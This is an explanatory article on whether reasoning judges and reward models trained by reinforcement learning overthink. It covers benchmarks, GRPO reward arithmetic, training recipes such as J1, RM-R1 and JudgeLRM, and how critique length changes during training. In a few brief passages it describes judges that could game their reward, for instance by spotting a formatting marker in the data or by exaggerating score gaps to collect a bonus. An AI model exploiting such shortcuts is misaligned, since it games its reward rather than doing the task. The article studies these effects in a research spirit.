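# Overthinking in AI judges and reward models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

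## What is a reasoning judge, and what would overthinking mean for it?

A reasoning judge is a language model that writes out an evaluation of another language model's answer before grading it. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward when they train a new model. Since early 2025 they have trained many of these judges by reinforcement learning, which gives each of the judge's outputs a numerical reward and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward usually depends only on the grade, so it doesn't directly keep the evaluation short, relevant or even sensible. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether trained judges overthink.

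### One comparison

Suppose a user asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. Answer A is quantum superposition, since the cat in the sealed box is metaphorically both alive and dead until someone looks. Answer B is the same sentence with the term changed to "entanglement", which is wrong because entanglement links the states of separate particles. A judge given the question and both answers might write that they differ in one term, that a cat both alive and dead is a case of superposition, and that A therefore has the right term. It then outputs its verdict, "A". Everything it wrote before the verdict is the critique.

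The critique here is invented, but the answers come from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested them on a model that writes no critique. The model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It scored a third answer 4.66, though that answer had the same error and added only a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

That model was a scalar reward model. A reward model is any model whose scores or preferences serve as the training signal for another model, which researchers call the policy. To build the scalar kind, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, and train it on pairs of answers with a known preference. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

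P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Under this formula, scores of 4.48 and 4.47 give nearly even odds, and the padded wrong answer has about a 54 percent chance of beating the correct one. A generative reward model, by contrast, writes text that includes its verdict. A judge that supplies training rewards is a generative reward model, so the two literatures overlap heavily.

Judges also differ in how many answers they receive at once. A pairwise judge gets two answers and picks the better one, while a pointwise judge gets one and scores it, say from 0 to 10. Pairwise judging allows direct comparison, which matters when the answers differ by one word, but it introduces position bias, meaning that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with no training as a judge, changed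 its verdict on 44 percent of one set of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A pointwise judge avoids this bias because it sees only one answer at a time, but it can give both answers the same score, which leaves the choice between them unresolved.

### Why developers wanted the critique first

A scalar reward model uses about the same amount of computation on an obvious comparison as on a subtle one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) makes this its main argument for judges that reason, because a model that writes before it decides can write more when the case is hard. People can also inspect a written critique, although it may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

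Early evidence suggested that the extra text helps. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 difficult pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent when it gave only a verdict, and 56.6 percent when prompted to write its own answer first and then analyse the two candidates. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model already trained to reason, rose with its reasoning effort setting, from 70.6 percent at low to 76.6 at medium and 80.9 at high.

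*Reward Reasoning Model* provides a cleaner test by holding the training data and starting model fixed. It compares a reasoning judge with a control called DirectJudge, which learns to give the verdict with no critique. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3 percent on the maths and code part of the RewardBench benchmark, against 90.9 for the control. On ordinary chat it scored 94.7 against 96.1, and on the harder chat pairs 81.1 against 85.1. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the advantage of reasoning was less than one point. So the case for a critique is strong where an answer contains a checkable error and much weaker elsewhere, and the chat results are weak evidence that reasoning can make a judge less accurate.

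### Rewarding the verdict

Reinforcement learning works most simply when a program can compute the reward, as it can for a maths problem by comparing the final answer with the known one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rewarding correct answers and adherence to the output format without constraining the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and partway through training the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them.

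Judging can be checked in the same way when each pair of answers has a label marking the better one. Whitehouse and colleagues give the judge a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. This is an outcome-only reward because it ignores the critique the judge writes before its verdict. A judge trained with reinforcement learning to write such a critique is a trained reasoning judge. A general reasoning model that is simply asked to judge, such as o3-mini above, is a prompted reasoning model.

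The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares outputs with one another. For one comparison the judge writes a group of G critiques, each with its verdict, and random sampling makes them differ. Each earns a reward r. The advantage of output i is then

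Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that output (the word fragments that models read and write) more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift away from a reference copy.

Here is an invented group of four for the Schrödinger pair, where A is correct:

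| Critique | Length | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the wrong term and stops | 60 tokens | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| Finds the wrong term, then rechecks it four times | 900 tokens | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| Praises the style of both answers and picks A | 150 tokens | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| Takes "entanglement" for the right term | 120 tokens | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 when computing the deviation, which would give advantages of +0.5 and −1.5; *OR Else* (2026) points out that the convention matters.) In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, every token of an output gets the advantage of the whole output. The four rounds of rechecking therefore receive the same positive advantage as the sentence that found the error, and so does the empty praise in the third critique. Whether real judges drift towards rechecking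 or empty praise as a result is an empirical question that depends on how often such text accompanies correct verdicts. *OR Else* also mentions a known bias in the GRPO objective that can favour longer responses.

If the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing about verdicts from that comparison. Rewarding +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. When a group is lopsided, the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. With four right verdicts out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1, while with seven right, the one wrong verdict gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions whose outcomes vary little, which for a judge are the comparisons it nearly always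 gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

### What counts as overthinking

The definition of overthinking has to refer to the verdict, because a long critique isn't necessarily too long. Suppose we stop a judge's critique of one comparison after n tokens, force a verdict, and repeat this many times. Let a(n) be the share of those verdicts that are correct, and let n* be the shortest length at which a(n) is highest. The judge overthinks when it writes more than n* tokens.

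What happens after n* can differ a good deal, and the word "overthinking" often covers all of it.

In the mildest case, the judge only produces unnecessary text. After finding the wrong term, it writes another 800 tokens, and its verdict is as accurate at the end as it was at n*. The extra computing time matters when a training run calls the judge millions of times.

Overthinking is harmful when a judge's accuracy, a(n), falls as its critique grows past n*, the length at which accuracy peaks. The text after n* then turns more correct verdicts wrong than it fixes. To show this, an experimenter has to control the length of critiques, for example by cutting them short. A correlation between longer critiques and wrong verdicts isn't enough, because hard comparisons would produce both.

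Reopened judgment is different in kind, because it describes what the critique contains rather than what happens to accuracy. The judge reaches a provisional verdict, then reverses it or starts again. *Reward Reasoning Model* prints an example in which the choice between two answers depends on whether an ambiguous instruction meant exponentiation or multiplication. The trained judge calls exponentiation more probable and prefers the first answer. It then writes "But wait", remarks that this is a bit confusing, leans towards multiplication and ends with a verdict for the second answer. The paper presents this as an example of more thorough comparison, and it may be one, since a judge corrects mistakes by going back over its judgments. It counts as overthinking only if, over many such cases, reopening the judgment doesn't improve the verdicts, and as harmful overthinking only if it makes them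 worse. Counting the word "wait" doesn't show whether reopening improves the verdicts, makes no difference or makes them worse.

Critique-length inflation is growth in the length of critiques during training without a matching gain in accuracy. The term describes a training run rather than a single critique, so a judge might overthink from the first day of training without its critiques ever getting longer. Growth alone would not qualify as inflation, since length and accuracy can rise together, as they did in *DeepSeek-R1*.

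The definition depends on the word "correct", which is less clear-cut in judging than in mathematics. The Schrödinger pair has an objectively correct verdict, but for two friendly replies to a request for dinner ideas, the label records only which one a single person preferred. A critique that reaches a different verdict from that label is not obviously wrong.

### What researchers know about reasoning models in general

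Most research on overthinking concerns models that solve problems, not models that judge. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks, and then declines as the reasoning becomes very long. Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times more than a model without reasoning training, for little gain, yet they reason too little about complex problems. Some of the studies in the survey find that reflection mostly confirms the answer already reached, which would make it wasted text in the sense above. The clearest loops of self-doubt appear with badly posed questions, where models identify early that a premise is missing but keep generating guesses about what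 the user meant.

Judges may overthink in the same ways as solvers, at least on pairs with a right answer. Tan and colleagues had models both solve and judge the JudgeBench questions, and overall the two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent and judged 56.6 percent correctly. If judging a hard maths answer is largely a matter of working out the maths, judges should share solvers' failures. But the scores differed more within subjects, where GPT-4o judged maths much better than it solved it, and code much worse. For chat pairs, the analogy has little basis. A pair of equally good replies does resemble a badly posed question, particularly when the prompt forbids a tie, but applying that resemblance to judges is a hypothesis that the survey's evidence doesn't test.

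### The benchmarks

Almost every accuracy figure for judges comes from a handful of test sets, and some of these have aged badly.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat (358 pairs) sets clearly better replies against worse ones. Chat Hard (456) uses trick questions and subtly wrong responses. Safety (740) tests whether the judge prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a helpful reply when it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct maths and code with faulty versions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top models score above 95 percent on RewardBench, which is close to its ceiling. It adds that GPT-4 chose some of the Chat Hard labels, which favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with four answers per question, and models score about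 20 points lower on it.

RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. Each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted, so the test can compare a terse correct answer with a long, heavily formatted wrong one. In 2024 the best reward model averaged 70.1 percent. By July 2025 Whitehouse and colleagues had measured 88.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so the early scores are a poor guide to current judges.

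JudgeBench consists of the 350 pairs described above, on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent rather than 50. *J4R* (2025) notes that the set is small and narrow. Small differences in score deserve little weight, because with 350 pairs a score near 70 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way, and a single coding pair changes the coding score by more than two points.

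*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human votes between chatbot replies. The second uses established tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, where a program can check which answers are correct. Frick and colleagues also trained models on the scores of different reward models, and found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after training.

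PandaLM's test set is the oldest of the group. People labelled its pairs of answers, but *PandaLM* (2023) took those answers from models such as LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, whose mistakes are very different from those of current systems.

A benchmark's age matters especially when measuring overthinking, because older benchmarks may be easy for current judges. When a judge already gets 95 percent of the pairs right after a short critique, writing more can barely improve its accuracy and can easily look wasteful. The same rechecking could help on harder pairs, so a finding of overthinking on RewardBench applies only to easy comparisons until someone repeats it on difficult ones.

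## How does reinforcement learning train a judge to reason?

The first language-model judges were ordinary chat models prompted to judge. Developers later fine-tuned them on example critiques or used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the next step, inspired by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

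Five recipes from 2025 set the pattern. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained small chat models by reinforcement learning alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, had their chat models imitate stronger models' critiques first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek's own judge, DeepSeek-GRM. The other two are J1, from Whitehouse and colleagues, and RRM, the judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*. All five use GRPO. (In the table, 7B means 7 billion parameters.)

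| Judge | Starting models | Labelled comparisons for reinforcement learning | Example critiques beforehand | Reward for a right / wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B and 7B | 100,000 | None | +2.0 / −1.5, plus smaller terms |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct or DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | 64,000 for the Instruct models | About 8,700, for the Instruct models only | +1 / −1 |
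| RRM | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | About 420,000 | None | +1 / −1 |
| J1 | Llama, 8B and 70B | 22,000 | None | 1 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Mainly Gemma-2-27B | 237,000 | Self-written, filtered by verdict | +1 / −1 |

The choice of starting model matters for overthinking. Qwen2.5-Instruct and the Llama models are ordinary chat models, whereas the DeepSeek-R1-distilled models had already learned to reason at length by imitating about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. RRM needed no example critiques, but its starting model had been trained on a lot of long reasoning. A judge built on such a model may have picked up any habit of rechecking before it was trained to judge.

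### Where the labels come from

Human votes are expensive, so developers manufacture many of the labelled comparisons.

J1's training set is entirely synthetic. Whitehouse and colleagues took 17,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset. To make the worse answer to a WildChat request, a language model writes a "noisy" variant of the request and then answers the variant. Suppose a user wants a vegetarian dinner for four and the variant leaves out "vegetarian". The model may then write a recipe for chicken stew, which is a good answer to the variant but a bad one to the original. For a maths problem, the worse answer is a sampled solution that ends in the wrong result. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the way they were made determines which answer counts as worse. But if the variant only rephrases the request,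 the "worse" answer may be just as good, and the label is close to arbitrary.

About 180,000 of RRM's 420,000 pairs start from questions with checkable answers. Small DeepSeek-R1-distilled models answer each question several times, a program checks the results, and a correct answer and an incorrect one form a pair. For another 80,000, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers. The rest come from two existing collections, Skywork and Tülu 3, with 80,000 pairs each. The judges' training mixtures used different proportions. Skywork supplied five of every eight comparisons in the 32B judge's mixture, and the 7B judge's mixture left out the checkable questions.

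RM-R1 takes about three quarters of its roughly 72,000 comparisons from Skywork too, and adds 10,000 pairs of maths solutions and 8,000 pairs of programs, some with inserted bugs. Chen and colleagues first removed about 30 percent of the Skywork data. In one of its sources, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked, so a judge could have earned the full reward by looking for the marker. *Reward Reasoning Model* mentions no such cleaning when it describes its data.

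JudgeLRM uses GPT-4's scores for each answer as labels, so the judge is rewarded for agreeing with GPT-4 even when GPT-4 is wrong. Some other recipes use checked maths results instead, so a "correct" verdict does not mean the same thing in every recipe.

### What the judge has to write

The prompt sets the form of the critique. JudgeLRM prompts the judge to reason step by step and then score each answer from 1 to 10. J1 prompts the judge to write evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, its own reference answer. RRM's prompt rules out ties.

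RM-R1's prompt for its Instruct models is the most elaborate. The judge first classifies the task as "reasoning" or "chat". For reasoning tasks, which involve maths, code or multi-step inference, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. For chat tasks, which include safety questions, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies the weights, and compares the answers criterion by criterion.

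DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own criteria for each case, which Liu and colleagues call principles, before it critiques and scores the answers. In a preliminary test, they found that principles help only when they are good. On RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1 percent without principles and 75.9 percent with principles it had written itself. Filtering these to keep only principles that had led to a correct score raised the result to 77.8 percent. The weaker Gemma-2-27B went from 59.1 percent to 64.0 with its own principles and 68.0 with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct labels, so the filtered results are best treated as an upper limit.

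### Example critiques before reinforcement learning

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge a sample of the training comparisons. About a quarter of its critiques reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat pairs. The researchers gave those cases to OpenAI's o3, together with the faulty critique and the correct answer, and o3 wrote a new critique that reached the correct verdict. The Instruct models then learned to imitate the full set of critiques. The DeepSeek-R1-distilled models skipped this stage.

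DeepSeek-GRM learns from critiques that untrained judges write. Liu and colleagues sample several critiques for each comparison and discard those with wrong verdicts. They also discard a comparison as too easy if every critique gets it right. For comparisons so hard that no sampled critique succeeds, they also sample critiques with the right answer in the prompt. They noticed that these hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, since a judge given the answer can reach the right verdict without working it out. The critiques that o3 wrote for RM-R1 were produced in a similar way and may have the same fault.

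The benefit of reinforcement learning varies. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which averaged 85.8 percent on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised that to 89.5. Adding rubrics and the sorting step to the prompt brought it to 90.8, and the full recipe with example critiques reached 91.4. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, yet it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The last gain, from 90.8 to 91.4, is smaller than the margin of error, about one point either way for a benchmark of this size.

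Liu and colleagues' results suggest that example critiques and reinforcement learning partly substitute for each other. Reinforcement learning raised their judge's average score across several benchmarks from 66.1 to 68.7 when it had not been trained on the filtered critiques, but only from 68.8 to 69.9 when it had.

J1 was trained with reinforcement learning on the same 22,000 pairs that an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on with DPO. At 8B, J1 scored 42.0 percent on JudgeBench against EvalPlanner's 30.2, and 85.7 against 83.0 on RewardBench. At 70B, J1 led by less on JudgeBench, 60.0 to 56.6, and trailed by half a point on RewardBench. The benefit of reinforcement learning over DPO is therefore clearest in the smaller model.

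### What earns the reward

RRM and RM-R1 use the simplest reward rule, which gives +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. DeepSeek-GRM scores each answer separately, so it gets +1 only when the best answer scores higher than all the others. A tie for the top score gets −1. When there is only one answer to grade, its score must equal the label.

The standard version of J1 receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A variant is rewarded only if its verdict is correct in both orders of the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs. It scores the two answers in separate runs, and both runs receive a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. This method doesn't need labelled scores, which are much harder to collect than preferences.

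JudgeLRM has the most detailed reward, the sum of four terms:

- Format: +1.0 if the reasoning and scores appear in the right tags, −0.5 if a score is outside 1 to 10, and −1.0 for severe formatting errors.
- Ordering: +2.0 if the two scores put the answers in the labelled order, and −1.5 otherwise.
- Closeness: +1.0 if both scores match the labels exactly, or +0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
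- Confidence: +0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as the labelled gap.

Suppose GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5. Some possible outputs would earn:

| Judge's scores | Format | Ordering | Closeness | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
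| 5 and 8 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

"Confidence" here means only the width of the gap, regardless of how certain the judge claims to be in its critique. An exaggerated gap still earns the bonus, as the third row shows.

The ordering term dominates when a group contains both right and wrong orderings. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the smaller terms determine the advantages when every output has the order right. If two outputs earn 4.2 and two earn 3.6, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if two had been right and two wrong under a plain verdict reward. The judge would learn nothing from this group under a plain verdict reward, whereas JudgeLRM learns to reproduce GPT-4's exact numbers. That may help, since removing the closeness and confidence terms lowered the 7B judge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM from 78.3 to 75.8 percent. However, PandaLM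 has only about 1,000 test items, and the drop is close to its margin of error.

None of these rewards depends on the content of the critique. Liu and colleagues trained a second model, the closest thing to a grader of critiques, to pick out DeepSeek-GRM's better outputs when they sample many and combine the scores. But its training labels recorded only whether the final scores were right, and it isn't used in the reinforcement learning.

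In an example from *RM-R1*, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The trained judge gives accuracy 40 percent of the weight, marks down the first answer for listing symptoms the judge calls untypical, including vision loss, and correctly picks the second. The paper presents this as a judgment based on content, and it is, compared with that of another judge that praised the first answer for its organised list. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and vision loss is a recognised complication. The training reward would not penalise the judge's doubtful claim about vision loss, because the verdict was right.

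The critique's form therefore comes mostly from the starting model, the prompt and any example critiques. Reinforcement learning selects among the critiques that these make likely. The KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, also limits how much the critique changes, but its strength varies widely. Liu and colleagues made it larger than usual so that they could do without a format reward. Whitehouse and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for the 8B J1 model but turned the penalty off for the 70B model to encourage exploration.

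### Recipes from 2026

Newer recipes keep the verdict reward and add more structure to the training. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric and a judge to score answers against it, one at a time. It alternates between training the two, holding one fixed while it updates the other, and rewards the judge based on whether its scores match the human preference.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, reward the judge for part of its critique as well as its overall verdict. Their judge, STEP-GRM, lists its criteria, names a winner or a tie on each, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model, called a probe, is given the two answers and a single criterion, without the judge's overall verdict, and judges the answers on that criterion. The judge's reward is 1 for a correct overall verdict, plus the share of its criteria on which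 the probe agrees, plus a small amount for format. With a correct verdict and agreement on three criteria out of four, the reward is 1.75 before the format term. The probe was trained on critiques by a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, so a criterion counts as correctly decided when the judge's decision matches the one a model of that kind would make.

The recipe is also far more selective about data. After fine-tuning on 20,000 example critiques, the judge evaluates each remaining comparison eight times. Chen and colleagues keep the comparisons it gets right two to six times and train on a sample of only 5,000. This suits GRPO because a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong gives it no signal about verdicts. Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward alone raised the 4B judge's RewardBench accuracy only from 83.1 to 83.5 percent, while the full recipe reached 85.3 percent.

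*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests a reward for the critique alone. It trains critics to write feedback that another model uses to revise an answer. A judge model grades the feedback on six qualities, including whether it is specific and faithful. This fills the gap in the 2025 recipes, but it adds another judge, whose grades may be wrong.

### Does it matter whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1?

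J1's developers chose 1 and 0, while RRM, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM use +1 and −1. This choice should make no difference in GRPO, because the advantages stay the same for any rescaled reward r′ = a·r + b with a greater than zero (here a is 2 and b is −1):

A′ᵢ = (a·rᵢ + b − a·mean(r) − b) / (a·std(r)) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) = Aᵢ

J1 samples five outputs per comparison. If three are right, each right output gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22 under either scheme.

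But Whitehouse and colleagues report different results when they add a negative reward for wrong verdicts to the 8B J1. The table below compares their two scores with the range from six other variants of the same judge, which differ in the prompt, the output format, the format reward, the KL penalty, or a bonus for more varied output. FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge notices that an answer has broken one of several instructions, such as a word limit.

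| Benchmark | Approximate size | 1 / 0 | With negative reward | Difference | Six other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 | 59.2 | 59.1 | −0.1 | 58.3 to 59.7 |
| PPE Preference | 10,200 | 60.3 | 60.0 | −0.3 | 59.1 to 60.7 |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 | 73.4 | 70.8 | −2.6 | 69.8 to 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 85.7 | 85.4 | −0.3 | 84.1 to 85.8 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 42.0 | 44.9 | +2.9 | 39.4 to 44.3 |
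| FollowBenchEval | 205 | 48.3 | 42.0 | −6.3 | 41.0 to 50.2 |

Whitehouse and colleagues don't state the size of the negative reward, but its size can't explain the differences, because any penalty gives the same advantages as long as each output earns one of two values.

Unparsable outputs, from which the training software can't extract a verdict, could break the equivalence. The paper doesn't say how they are scored. If they earn 0 in both schemes, they count the same as a wrong verdict under 1/0 but better than one under +1/−1. In a group with four wrong verdicts and one unparsable output, the 1/0 scheme gives every output an advantage of 0, while the +1/−1 scheme gives the unparsable output an advantage of +2, which trains the judge to write more like it. This is unlikely to explain the results, because a judge that had learned to write unparsable outputs should do worse everywhere, and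 accuracy on the two largest test sets barely moved. A format reward also didn't noticeably help J1, which suggests that badly formed outputs were rare.

A second possibility is that the software subtracted the group's mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Moving from 1/0 to +1/−1 would then double every advantage and make the KL penalty relatively weaker. But the FollowBenchEval score stayed at 48.3 when Whitehouse and colleagues removed that penalty, so weakening it probably doesn't explain the 6.3-point fall.

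The remaining explanation is chance, which fits most of the table. The differences are ten pairs on JudgeBench and thirteen on FollowBenchEval, and gaps of that size could easily arise by chance on such small test sets. RM-Bench is larger, so test size explains less of the difference there. However, the 1/0 judge beat all seven variants on RM-Bench. The negative-reward judge had the second-lowest score, 70.8, but the other six also scored between 1.1 and 3.6 points below the 1/0 judge. The 1/0 run may therefore have been lucky. Training involves random sampling at every step, so two runs of the same recipe would produce somewhat different judges.

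If two schemes that should be equivalent can differ by 3 points on JudgeBench and 6 on FollowBenchEval, then gaps of that size between other single runs are weak evidence that one recipe is better. This also applies to J1's other ablations, including the finding that a format reward slightly hurts performance. J1's tables give only one score per variant, so developers would have to train the same recipe several times with different random seeds to measure the noise directly.

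## Do critiques grow longer during training, and what drives the growth?

Some judges' critiques grow longer during reinforcement learning, others settle at a modest length, and in one run the critiques shrank before they grew. JudgeLRM, J1 and RM-R1 all plot output length over training. Their curves differ too much to support a general rule that training makes judges write more, and the arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why.

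### The published curves

Chen and colleagues trained JudgeLRM for one pass through its 100,000 comparisons. Critiques from both the 3B and 7B judges grew longer during training, and the 7B judge wrote more. Both had a cap of 2,048 tokens. A side experiment gave a bonus reward to any critique longer than 120 tokens, so the critiques were probably short at first.

J1 reports that the critiques of most of its 8B pairwise judges converged at around 500 tokens during training, while those of its pointwise judge stayed between 300 and 400. The paper attributes the difference to the pointwise judge having no second response to compare. But a pointwise judge has to run once for each response, so it writes 600 to 800 tokens per pair, more than the pairwise judge. The pairwise judges' training reward rose steadily and then levelled off.

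Chen and colleagues tracked two RM-R1 training runs, both starting from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one, reinforcement learning began immediately. Critiques lengthened steadily, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. In the other, the model first learned to imitate stronger models' critiques, so its critiques were already long when reinforcement learning began. They shortened, then gradually lengthened again, and the reward rose smoothly throughout.

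The imitation stage may well have made the second run stable, but the runs also differed in their rewards. The judge trained without imitation received 1 for a correct verdict and another 1 for correct formatting, while the judge trained with it received +1 or −1 for the verdict alone. In Chen and colleagues' ablations, the version without imitation also had a plainer prompt, with no instructions to write rubrics. Any of these differences could affect length.

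### Why did RM-R1's reward drop?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the late drop might reflect problems such as overfitting. If the curve shows reward on the training comparisons, as such curves usually do, overfitting is an odd explanation, because an overfitted model typically scores well on its training data and worse on new cases.

The growing length could have caused the drop more directly. RM-R1 capped outputs at 8,192 tokens, and a critique that hits the cap ends before its verdict, so it would lose the points for both verdict and format. If more and more critiques hit the cap, the reward would fall quickly. The model's writing could also have broken down for reasons unrelated to length. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, a tenth of the value in the 8B J1. A plot of the share of critiques that hit the cap would help separate these explanations.

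A late collapse needn't affect the released judge, because developers may choose a checkpoint from well before the end of the length curve. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO with a 4,096-token cap and chose checkpoints by their performance on held-out data. The best ones came after 100 to 200 training steps. Whitehouse and colleagues also selected their models by accuracy, using RewardBench.

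### Does any of this count as inflation?

To detect critique-length inflation, researchers need to measure length and accuracy at the same points in training.

JudgeLRM's critiques grew longer during training, and its agreement with human labels rose substantially. The 7B judge agreed with those labels on 78.3 percent of the PandaLM comparisons, against 64.0 percent for the model it started from. But that gain is measured over the whole run, so the later growth in length may have contributed nothing to it. The 3B judge wrote less and scored almost as high, at 77.7 percent. Because the two judges also differ in size, comparing them reveals little about how much the extra text helped.

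J1's critiques stopped growing at about the length where they converged, so that recipe shows no sign of continuing inflation. The RM-R1 run with imitation doesn't look inflated either, because its reward kept rising as its critiques lengthened. Early in that run, though, the reward rose while the critiques became shorter, which suggests that the judge had picked up some unnecessary text from the critiques it imitated. This evidence is indirect, since the judge was learning other things at the same time and might have improved even faster with longer critiques.

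The best candidate for inflation is the end of the RM-R1 run without imitation, where the reward fell after critiques had grown throughout the run. However, the reward combined verdicts with formatting, so the drop doesn't prove that the verdicts got worse. Even if they did, the reward curve wouldn't show that the extra length caused the decline.

### Other reasoning models grow and shrink too

Research on models that solve problems shows that responses don't always grow longer under this kind of training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. Response length collapsed when the training data was ViRL39k, a set of image-based questions, but grew when the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of harder maths problems. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the maths problems require.

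Judges' training data varies in a similar way. About two thirds of RM-R1's comparisons involve reasoning tasks such as maths and code, while maths makes up less than a quarter of J1's. This fits with RM-R1's critiques growing steadily and J1's levelling off, but the two judges also differ in starting model, size and prompt, so the data may not be the cause.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO made responses shrink to almost nothing, as the model learned to answer without reasoning first. Adding a reward for reasoning quality, without a length penalty, instead made responses grow until they became unstable, with no matching gain in correctness. Judges such as STEP-GRM, which earn part of their reward from the content of the critique, might face similar pressure to write more, though this result from audio reasoning is only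 weak evidence about them.

Length can also fall for a healthier reason, when a model learns to finish its answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B became shorter during training. Early responses were often long and repetitive, and some used up the token limit before giving an answer, so shorter responses could earn more reward.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, provides the clearest evidence that responses can grow without need. The model's responses to simple questions that it had answered perfectly on its first attempt kept getting longer. In a separate test, a loose output format made length climb rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The same pattern in a judge would be a clear case of inflation.

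### Extra text costs nothing

An outcome-only reward does not penalise length. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue, in what they present as a theorem, that this makes overthinking optimal for any reasoning model trained with such a reward.

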